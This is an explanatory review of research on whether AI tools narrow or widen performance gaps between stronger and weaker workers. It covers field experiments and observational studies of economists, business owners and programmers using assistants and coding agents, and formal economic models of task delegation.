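The study is observational, since nobody assigned AI to economists at random. Economists who are more exposed to AI may work in different fields, use different methods or be at different stages of their projects. Seniority is also a poor measure of skill. A senior economist who produces more papers may have better judgement, but may also have more co-authors, more funding and a backlog of ideas. Jiang and Wang found only weak evidence that AI raised the average number of working papers.

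Other studies of researchers complicate both halves of the result. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) compared social and behavioural scientists who adopted AI with similar ones who hadn't, and found the largest gains among people early in their careers, which would narrow the seniority gap. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), which covers 56,585 economics papers, reports that economists tend to credit more research assistants on papers where they disclose using AI than on their other papers. If AI mainly replaced assistants, we would expect fewer. Perhaps economists use both on their most ambitious projects. Both studies are also observational.

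A randomised trial would give a better answer about skill. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, Huang, Long and Pi (2025) registered one with more than 400 economics students and researchers. They planned to test everyone's writing and literature searches first, then randomise access to AI among people with similar scores.

One prominent paper on scientists should carry no weight. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 materials science researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper credited AI with 44% more new materials and 39% more patents. Many writers cited it as evidence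 that AI gives the best scientists the largest gains.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. Neither the paper nor its withdrawal is therefore evidence about whether AI widens skill gaps. Benzell and Myers don't include the paper among their ten studies, so their count of three doesn't depend on it, but reviews written before May 2025 may well rely on it.

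### What the tasks have in common

Open-ended problems alone can't explain why AI sometimes widens gaps. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, participants also faced a business problem, and AI closed most of the gap, but they only had to write an answer. The Kenyan owners had to run a business and were judged on how much money it made. GPT-4 could write a good answer about a shop's problems more easily than it could improve the shop.

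The Kenyan owners and the debaters both had to choose among more suggestions than they could use, some of them poor. The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on the task it got wrong had a related difficulty. The need to choose explains the main earnings experiment less well, because people there had to draw a conclusion from a single summary.

In all three tasks, people also couldn't quickly tell whether they had succeeded. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait weeks to learn whether it was a mistake, and could still blame a slow month. The judges marked the debates only after the competition ended, and earnings forecasts can't be checked for a year. A support worker, by contrast, often learns within minutes whether a suggestion solved the customer's problem. Without such feedback, people have to use what they already know to recognise good advice, which favours those who know more.

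No experiment has isolated these features. The studies that found widening differ from those that found narrowing in many other ways, including the country, the AI model, the participants and how the researchers measured skill. A direct test would give people the same AI advice on the same problem and vary only whether they had to choose among suggestions or how soon they saw the results. Benzell and Myers's formal account explains the mixed results by how people's skills at different parts of a job correlate, not by how open the task is.

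The Kenyan study is the strongest of the three as evidence about work because it has 640 participants, a control group and an outcome that matters to the people involved. However, owners reported their own income, and the surveys ended within about three months of the adviser's arrival. Owners who followed bad advice might have learned from it later, or investments that first looked like losses might have paid off. The debate study's results go in the same direction on two measures of ability, but the study is too small to show how large the difference is.

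The weaker Kenyan owners lost money by following poor suggestions from older models, so a model that makes fewer of them should help these owners most. A repeat of the experiment with a current model might find no loss among them. Stronger owners could still gain, because they can also do more with good advice. A better model would still have only the information the owner gave it. If weaker owners overlook the fact that explains their poor sales, or don't think to mention it, sensible advice may still not fit their business.

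## Among programmers, does AI favour beginners or experts?

When companies gave programmers early AI assistants, which suggest code, juniors gained more than seniors, although a large observational study of public code found the opposite. Studies of agents, which write, run and correct code themselves, show that understanding a task still helps, but they don't establish that experts now gain more than beginners.

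Much of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit" and proposes one or more commits to a project as a "pull request", which others usually review before merging. GitHub records both automatically, so researchers use them to measure output, even though a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a day's work.

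### Code completion

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, came out in June 2022 and suggested code as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Differences between participants suggested that such tools could help people move into programming careers. But the study tested only one short exercise, so it is a poor guide to ordinary work.

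In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three randomised experiments on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, according to the website ClawdBytes (2026), and less experienced developers gained much more than senior ones. Because access was random, this is the best evidence that code completion narrowed the gap within companies.

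The size of that narrowing is less certain because developers' output is hard to measure precisely. An earlier report by the same team, on a single Copilot experiment, found no significant change in merged pull requests (noted in Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*). Splitting developers into juniors and seniors makes the estimates even noisier because each group has fewer people.

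Junior programmers may gain more from AI simply because they use it more. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, a field experiment published by the Bank for International Settlements, programmers with an AI model wrote 55% more lines of code, but the gain was statistically significant mainly among juniors. Seniors used the model less often but accepted the same share of its suggestions, so the suggestions were probably about as useful to them. If seniors had used the model as often as juniors, the gap might have narrowed less.

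*Who is using AI to code?* studied a much larger group of programmers and reached the opposite conclusion. To estimate how much of the Python code on GitHub was written by AI, the researchers trained a classifier to tell AI code from human code. They needed examples of both that did the same job, so they took functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, had one language model describe each in English, and had a second model write new code from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

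The published version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 160,097 developers. It compares each developer's output in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised output by 3.6%. According to Corvinus University, where some of the researchers work, almost all of the gains went to experienced developers, although novices used AI most.

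In the preprint of *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found that AI wrote 41% of the code of people who had just joined GitHub and 28% of the code of the most experienced users. They expected this difference to reduce inequality between junior and senior programmers, other things being equal. But the published estimates suggest that newcomers got little extra output from their heavier use.

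However, the programmers chose when to use AI. Someone starting a new project might use more AI and make more commits for reasons unrelated to AI. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design isn't ideal for identifying causes. Years on GitHub are also an imperfect measure of experience, since a professional may open an account late in their career. The company experiments are therefore stronger evidence, at least about companies. Both results could be right if juniors in companies benefit from colleagues who assign suitable tasks and review their code, while newcomers to public projects have to find useful work themselves.

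*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to test how losing AI affects programmers. It compared the daily output of GitHub users in Italy with that of users in other European countries, more than 36,000 people in all. After the ban, less experienced users in Italy produced more code, and of better quality, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. This suggests that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down and helping experts.

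The rise among beginners was about 10%, but Kreitmeir and Raschky measured it over only two days. Beginners who could no longer experiment with a chatbot may have spent those days finishing work they had already started. ChatGPT also required more judgement than code completion, because programmers had to describe the problem, read the answer and fit it into their own code.

Pooling studies hasn't settled the disagreement. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. AI raised productivity by 0.33 SD on average. The gain was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, but only 0.19 SD in companies and 0.01 SD in open-source projects. The gains in companies and open-source projects were not distinguishable from zero.

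Results did not differ significantly between studies of students, studies of experienced programmers and studies of a mixture of the two. But 14 studies are too few to rule out a large difference, and they used different tasks and tools.

Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of people learning to program. Learners who had used AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't in exams where they could still use it, but no higher in exams where they couldn't. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, reported by Anthropic, developers who learned a programming library with AI understood the library less well than those who learned it without AI.

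### Experts working on their own projects

AI can increase the number of commits or pull requests without anyone getting more done, for example if programmers split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by defining the tasks in advance.

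The study included 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent.

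Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that tasks would take nearly 40% less time.

This trial included no beginners, so it can't show whether AI narrowed or widened a gap. Its developers also had unusual advantages over the AI, because they knew their projects well and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, with strict standards for new contributions. Fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. But the result shows that AI can slow experts down on work they know well, much as the best customer support workers in other studies lost some quality.

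It also shows that programmers' own estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work, while METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. The survey can't show whether experienced users gain more or just believe they do.

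In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI.

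METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say how much more. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. The 19% slowdown is good evidence about a small group of experts using early-2025 tools, but a poor guide to how experts perform with later agents.

### What predicts success with an agent?

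The largest study of agents and expertise is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, a person gave about four instructions, and after each one the agent read files, edited code and ran commands. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it.

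The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rate the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, rather than testing anyone's skill. The ratings depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they specified exactly which rules an account-checking script must follow and noticed the case it got wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a novice.

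The model also judged whether users had achieved their goals. "Verified success" also required solid evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while people rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. Novice sessions succeeded at least partly 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for the higher groups. Experts did only slightly better than intermediates on either measure. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% in the other groups.

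Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The success rate for each of the ten largest occupations was within seven percentage points of the rate for software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic concludes that a coding background matters less when people use agents, but that understanding the problem still helps.

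### Is expertise the cause?

Experts may have chosen easier tasks, or tasks better suited to an agent. To account for this, the researchers compared sessions from the same broad occupational group with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value. Novices still differed from the rest. The choice of task is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though tasks of the same type and value can still differ in difficulty.

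A bigger problem is that the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run tests is more likely to get a high expertise rating, and a test that passes also counts as evidence of success. A novice who never asks for a test may not be credited with verified success, even if their program works equally well. A session that goes badly can also make its user look less expert, because it contains more confusion and corrections.

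The looser measure partly addresses this objection because it doesn't require hard evidence. Novices did not reach even partial success in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% to 9% for intermediates and above. But the same model still judged whether sessions succeeded. Anthropic checked some of the model's other labels against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. That check supports the labels for types of work, but it doesn't test the expertise ratings.

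Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and both main findings help to advertise it by suggesting that people who can't program can use it and that skilled professionals' knowledge will help them get more from it. An outside test of users' skill, followed by an independent check of their finished work, would be more convincing.

Even if expertise does cause success, the study can't show that agents favour experts, because it has no sessions without AI. Suppose novices would have succeeded at 2% of the tasks on their own and experts at 25%. The agent would then have narrowed the gap between them from 23 percentage points to about 18. But if they would have succeeded at 14% and 20% on their own, the agent would have tripled the gap, from 6 points to about 18.

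### Who adopts agents, and who gains?

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, as the company introduced two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, while those one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. However, people in their first year at Microsoft were slightly more likely to try it than long-serving staff.

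Colleagues had a much larger influence. An engineer's odds of trying the agent were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it, compared with groups where nobody had. Engineers who had produced more pull requests before the rollout were also more likely to try the agent and to keep using it. These patterns could widen the gap in output if the most productive engineers, or those in well-informed teams, get a head start.

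Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that early adopters of either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without one. To see who gained most, the researchers compared each engineer's weeks with an agent to the same engineer's weeks without one. Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests in a week with three days of use. Juniors and senior managers both had larger percentage gains, although juniors were less likely to start using an agent.

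This is only an association, because engineers may use agents most in weeks when their tasks are easiest. The newest staff may also have been improving as they settled into the job. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) applied similar methods to several generations of tools, which allows a more direct comparison between assistants and agents. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. To estimate the effects of code completion and of agents that work alongside a programmer, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows how much weekly commits had risen about five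 to seven months after adoption.

| Developers, by earlier activity | Code completion | Agents working alongside a programmer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

The last column counts only commits that an agent wrote, as a percentage of the developer's earlier total.

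The least active developers had the largest percentage gains from all three kinds of tool, but the most active gained more in absolute terms. With agents that worked alongside them, the least active quarter averaged 0.4 commits a week at the start, so a 217% gain was less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter started at 20.7 and gained about 13. The relative gap narrowed and the absolute gap widened, as with code completion, so the move to agents did not reverse the direction of either.

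Less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled, though. An expert who spends most of the week reviewing other people's code may make few commits. People may also adopt tools when they are about to become busier, and the same amount of extra work is a larger percentage gain for someone who usually does little. Demirer and colleagues found that commits also rose among developers who adopted either of two tools without AI, by 14% for one tool and 23% for the other.

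Using all three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180%, but releases, the packaged versions of a program, by only about 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. A beginner who writes much more code may therefore still produce far less usable software than an expert.

The quality of the code could also differ between beginners and experts. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that developers had made with agents in open-source projects. Developers who contributed little to a project were more likely than its main contributors to merge an agent's code without running automated checks. If unchecked code more often contains mistakes, counting merged pull requests understates the gap between less experienced developers and experts.

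### Is coding skill losing value?

The small difference between occupations in the Claude Code data suggests that people now need less coding skill to get a working program. Most accountants and lawyers could write little code without an agent, so the five-point gap between them and software workers is probably much smaller than it would be without one. But the accountants and lawyers who choose to use a coding agent may be unusually good with computers. They also choose their own tasks, and a script that sorts one person's files can count as one success, the same as a change to a bank's payment system that requires much more skill.

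Anthropic's expertise rating doesn't separate subject knowledge from coding skill, which also makes the evidence that subject knowledge keeps its value less clear. The accountant in the earlier example understands accounts and can't program, but the study's sample request from an expert shows deep knowledge of the code itself. About 56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or managing other agents. In many of these, the user's expertise was probably in programming.

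The results suggest that people can now get working code without being able to write it themselves, but that they do better if they can say precisely what it should do and notice when it does something else. An accountant may know enough to do both for a script that checks accounts, but a large program that many people maintain probably still requires a programmer's knowledge.

Researchers could test which kind of knowledge matters more by asking accountants who can't program and programmers who don't know accounting to write the same accounting scripts, and randomly deciding who gets an agent. If coding skill is losing value, the agent should remove most of the programmers' advantage in writing the scripts. If subject knowledge keeps its value, the accountants should still be better at noticing when a script produces the wrong accounts.

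## Why do the experiments disagree?

Economists have proposed two main explanations for why AI narrows gaps in some experiments and widens them in others. Benzell and Myers argue that the effect depends on whether workers who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the others, and on how good the AI is compared with each worker. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish skill at carrying out work from judgement about what is worth doing. In both theories, a tool can narrow a gap at first and then widen it as the tool improves.

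### A job with two tasks

In Benzell and Myers's model, a job combines two tasks, such as analysing data and writing a report about it, and each worker has a level of skill at each task. If the tasks matter equally, a worker's output is

output = √(input to task 1 × input to task 2)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. Without AI, the inputs are the worker's own skills, so someone with skills of 4 and 9 at the two tasks produces √36, or 6. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, getting better at one task raises output more for someone who is already good at the other. For example, a better analysis adds little to a report if readers can't follow the writing.

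Suppose an AI can do one of the tasks, and its capability is measured on the same scale as the workers' skills. A worker delegates the task if the AI's capability exceeds their own skill and otherwise does the task themselves, so the input to that task is the larger of the two values. Benzell and Myers assume that workers know which is larger.

### When one worker is better at both tasks

Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 4 at task 1 and 9 at task 2, while a weak worker has skills of 1 and 2.25. The strong worker is better at both tasks, so skill at one task is positively correlated with skill at the other. The table shows what happens when AI can do task 1.

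| AI's capability at task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Until the AI's capability passes 4, only the weak worker has a reason to use it, so the gap narrows. After that, both workers delegate task 1 to the AI and differ only in task 2, where the strong worker is four times as skilled. Each further improvement in the AI then adds twice as much to the strong worker's output as to the weak worker's. The gap returns to its original size at a capability of 9 and keeps growing.

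An effect that changes direction like this is called non-monotonic. But the ratio of the two outputs falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, so a researcher who measured only relative gaps would see no widening.

The later widening also depends on how the tasks combine. Benzell and Myers's more general formula covers jobs in which good work on one task can make up for poor work on the other. In the extreme case, output is the average of the two inputs. The same workers then start 4.9 points apart, and an AI with a capability of 4 at task 1 reduces the gap to 3.4 points. Further improvements in the AI don't change the gap, because a better input to task 1 adds the same amount to everyone's output.

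### When each worker is better at a different task

Now suppose the two skills are negatively correlated, so that the stronger worker has skills of 4 and 1 and the weaker worker has skills of 1 and 2.25. Without AI, the stronger worker produces 2 and the weaker worker produces 1.5.

If AI can do task 2, the stronger worker benefits first, because they are bad at that task. When the AI's capability is 2.25, the stronger worker produces 3, while the weaker worker, who can do the task just as well alone, still produces 1.5. The gap triples from 0.5 to 1.5 without narrowing first.

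If AI can do task 1 instead, the weaker worker benefits first and overtakes the other at an AI capability of about 1.8. At about 2.8, the worker who started behind produces 2.5, while the one who started ahead still produces 2. The gap is 0.5, the same as before, but the workers have swapped places. A researcher who compared only the spread of output with and without AI would find no change, so Benzell and Myers stress the importance of following individual workers.

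### When AI does both tasks

If AI can do both tasks at least as well as the better worker at each, everyone delegates everything and the gap disappears, whether skills are positively or negatively correlated. Noy and Zhang's experiment comes close to this case, since many of the professionals handed in ChatGPT's text with few or no changes.

Before that point, the gap depends on how evenly the AI improves. In the earlier example, the strong worker has skills of 4 and 9 at the two tasks, and the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2.25. With an AI whose capability is 16 at task 1 but only 2.25 at task 2, they produce 12 and 6, and the gap of 6 is wider than the one they started with. Raising the AI's capability at task 2 to 4 brings the weak worker up to 8 and cuts the gap to 4. In this model, the gap therefore closes fastest when the AI improves evenly at both tasks.

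Benzell and Myers warn against reading too much into that equality, because their model leaves out tasks that AI can't do. Real jobs usually include some of these, such as winning a client's trust, and workers would still differ in how well they do them.

### How are skills correlated in practice?

People who are good at one kind of thinking are usually good at another. Benzell and Myers report that studies find correlations of about 0.7 between mathematical and verbal skills. Cognitive and social skills are also positively correlated, with correlations of 0.1 to 0.7. Social and manual skills tend to be negatively correlated, at −0.4 to −0.6.

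Benzell and Myers also examined the maths and verbal scores of 1,618 working Americans on the SAT, a university entrance test. The correlation between the two scores was 0.61 overall, nearly 0.8 among workers in food preparation and cleaning, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in legal services and the information sector. They found no industry or occupation in which it was negative.

They suggest this explains why most experiments found narrowing. The AI systems tested so far were mostly better than the worst workers but not better than the best, and they did cognitive tasks, for which skills are positively correlated. This matches the early part of the first table, where only the weak worker benefits.

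The correlation within a company can be quite different, though. Suppose a company hires only people who would produce 6. It might employ someone with skills of 4 and 9 and someone with skills of 9 and 4. Among its staff, anyone who is better at one task must be worse at the other, even if the two skills are positively correlated in the population. Benzell and Myers prove that if companies sort workers perfectly by output, the correlation within each company is always negative. If companies hired at random, it would be the same as in the population.

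Perfect sorting is unrealistic, since it would leave no performance gap within a company for an experiment to study, but it shows how AI could create a gap. If an AI with a capability of 9 takes over task 1, the employee with skills of 4 and 9 produces 9, while the one with skills of 9 and 4 still produces 6.

### The cost of trusting a weaker tool

In this model, access to AI can never make a worker do worse, because workers use it only when it is better than they are. Some Kenyan business owners and BCG consultants did do worse with AI, so the assumption that people delegate wisely must sometimes be wrong. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this assumption is "not innocuous".

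If the weak worker, with skills of 1 and 2.25, delegates task 1 to an AI with a capability of only 0.25, their output halves from 1.5 to 0.75. If the strong worker ignores the AI and still produces 6, the gap widens from 4.5 to 5.25, and the ratio doubles from 4 to 8. The gap narrows if the strong worker is the one who relies on an AI that is worse than they are at the task. Delegating task 1 to an AI with a capability of 1 would halve the strong worker's output from 6 to 3, while the weak worker, who is as good as that AI at the task, would still produce 1.5.

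Delegating well is difficult partly because the quality of an AI's answers varies so much between similar tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge across a river. The pylons are problems the AI can solve, and the planks between them sag more the longer they are. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the journey on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Someone who knows only the AI's average quality may therefore trust it too much.

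An AI can improve and make fewer mistakes without the remaining ones becoming easier to predict. People who can't tell where it is reliable may delegate tasks it does badly and keep tasks it does well, while people who can tell may benefit from an AI that others would be right to avoid.

People may also delegate unwisely, from their employer's point of view, even when they know exactly how good the AI is. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. If the worker redoes the task after spotting an error, the chance of success with delegation is

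AI's success rate + (AI's error rate × share of errors spotted × worker's success rate)

In one of their illustrations, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. A worker who spots half of the AI's errors succeeds 78% of the time. One who spots about 38% of them does as well as without AI.

The worker may still prefer not to check. In the same illustration, the worker values success at 8, failure at −6, and the effort of doing the task by hand at −2. Their expected payoff is 2.5 by hand and 3.1 if they delegate without checking. The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and bears less of the burden of effort, so its expected payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9 when the worker delegates without checking. These values are invented, but the same conflict arises whenever a worker saves effort and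 someone else bears most of the harm from mistakes.

Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can lead one worker to do everything by hand and another to delegate everything. Workers who are good at spotting errors gain from AI, while those who are bad at it may become less useful to their employer. This probably widens the original performance gap if strong performers are better at spotting errors, but it may not if weaker performers spot them just as well.

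Making an AI more helpful can lower people's average output. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) considers an AI that sometimes helps a lot and sometimes fails completely. If it becomes more helpful when it works but fails just as often, people have less reason to put in effort of their own, so they do worse when it fails. Under some conditions, this loss exceeds the gain from the better answers.

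Weaker workers can also benefit less from AI when they make mistakes about what to delegate to it. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* estimates that AI would reduce performance inequality nearly twice as much if people judged their own ability accurately.

### Carrying out work and judging it

Agrawal and colleagues instead divide skill into three parts. In their model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds, as a designer does when refining a product. "Implementation skill" is how well the worker carries out each improvement. "Opportunity judgement" is the ability to see what could be improved next, and the process ends when the worker can't find anything. "Payoff judgement" is the ability to act well on a result, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment after a diagnosis.

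AI substitutes for implementation skill, which helps people who have little of it. But it also makes each improvement more worthwhile, which helps people who find many of them. In the simplest version of the model, the value of someone's work is

number of improvements × (value of each improvement without the tool + tool quality ÷ implementation skill)

The average number of improvements a person makes depends on their opportunity judgement. Someone who finds another improvement two-thirds of the time makes two on average, and someone who finds one 80% of the time makes four.

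A tool can narrow the gap between two workers who each make two improvements but differ in implementation skill. Suppose each improvement is worth 8 for the more skilled worker and 4 for the less skilled one. The tool adds 1 to the value of each improvement for the more skilled worker and 2 for the less skilled one, who has half the skill. Their totals rise from 16 and 8 to 18 and 12, so the gap falls from 8 to 6.

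Now suppose two workers have equal implementation skill, but one finds four improvements and the other finds two. Each improvement is worth 8 without the tool and 9 with it. The tool raises their totals from 32 and 16 to 36 and 18, so the gap grows from 16 to 18.

Real workers differ in both implementation skill and opportunity judgement. Agrawal and colleagues show that if workers differ enough in implementation skill compared with opportunity judgement, a better tool first reduces the spread in the value of their work and later increases it. If they differ only in judgement, the spread increases from the start. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that most AI experiments so far may have captured the early, equalising phase, while the evidence that computers increased inequality may reflect the later one.

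In this version of the model, "value" means the worth of the work minus the effort it takes. The tool helps only by saving effort, and the work is no more likely to succeed than before. Less skilled workers gain more because they needed more effort to reach a given standard. Most experiments on skill gaps measure output rather than value, so they don't test this result directly.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) give a simpler account in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They argue that strong call-centre workers stand out because they can predict the best reply to a customer, and that weaker workers catch up because AI can predict it equally well. For an example of AI widening the gap, they rely on Toner-Rodgers's discredited paper about scientists, but their theory doesn't depend on it. *The Economics of Bicycles for the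 Mind* uses other examples of widening, including the Kenyan entrepreneurs, the Spanish debaters and a study by Tranchero in which data-driven predictions increased innovation more at companies with deeper knowledge of their field.

### Do the theories predict results?

Both theories can explain most of the experiments, but so far they have mainly been applied to results researchers already knew. Benzell and Myers sort their ten studies by whether the gap grew or shrank. To predict which would happen, they would need to know how skilled each group was at each part of the job and how good the AI was at those same parts. They don't have these measurements for the ten studies, and their SAT data come from different people doing different work.

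Without those measurements, the model can fit almost any result, including either outcome for the BCG consultants. They had passed a very selective hiring process, which makes a negative correlation between their skills more likely. If AI had widened the gap between them, the explanation could be that AI did a task at which the stronger consultants were relatively weak. Since the gap seems to have narrowed, the explanation can instead be that AI did a task at which the weaker consultants were worse.

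The model also fits the debate experiment. Without ChatGPT, scholarship holders debated no better than other students, but with it they debated better. If scholarship holders were good at choosing arguments but bad at finding them, and the opposite was true of other students, an AI that finds arguments would create this gap. But Roldán-Monés didn't measure those skills separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

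In the judges' marks from the same experiment, weaker students gained in clarity, while stronger students gained in other qualities, such as credibility. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation and that these other qualities reflect judgement. That is plausible, but credibility could just as easily count as implementation, since ChatGPT can find evidence for a student's argument.

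The Kenyan study is harder for both theories to explain. In Benzell and Myers's model, the weaker owners should have ignored bad advice and lost nothing. Agrawal and colleagues treat the study as an exception for "the very unskilled", but the owners who lost money were the lower-performing half of a sample in which about half had finished college. A better explanation is that weaker owners mistakenly delegated decisions to the AI, though the evidence that they were worse at recognising bad advice is indirect.

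*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* offers a simpler rule. It finds that AI helps most consistently with structured tasks, and that gaps are more likely to persist or widen when a task is ambiguous or requires judgement. It treats a task's ambiguity as more important than its complexity. This rule is easier to apply in advance than either formal theory, because a researcher can rate a task's ambiguity without testing anyone's skills. But it doesn't specify how ambiguous a task must be before gaps are likely to persist or widen, and AI narrowed the gap on the fairly open-ended problem that Cruces and colleagues set.

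A convincing test would require researchers to publish a prediction of which group would gain more before the experiment began. They could base it on measurements of each participant's skill at the separate parts of a job and of the AI's performance alone on the same parts. They would also need to record what people delegated to the AI, because the prediction could fail either because the theory is wrong or because people delegated poorly.

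### Why a newer model can change the result

An experiment usually tests one version of an AI, which in Benzell and Myers's model corresponds to one row of the first table. Researchers who tested an AI with a capability of 4 would find that it narrowed the gap from 4.5 to 3. If they repeated the experiment a few years later with an AI whose capability was 16, they would find that it widened the gap from 4.5 to 6. Both results would be correct, even though the workers and the job were the same.

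The best evidence on how gaps change with better models comes from experiments that compare many models at once. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators either no AI or one of 13 language models. The models were trained with different amounts of computing power, a rough guide to capability. For every tenfold increase in computing power, translators who had been slow on a first task without AI took 21.1% less time, compared with 4.9% for those who had been fast. Better models therefore narrowed the speed gap further, with no sign of a reversal across the models tested.

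Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this difference, because Merali assigned the models at random. But Merali measured skill only by speed, so the experiment can't show whether the gap in translation quality also narrowed. The best models Merali tested date from 2024.

How well an AI performs alone may also be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) describes a later experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each worked with one of 13 models or without AI. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI scored an average of 3.52 out of 7, while people with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the work of the weakest models but worsened that of the strongest, which scored above 6 alone.

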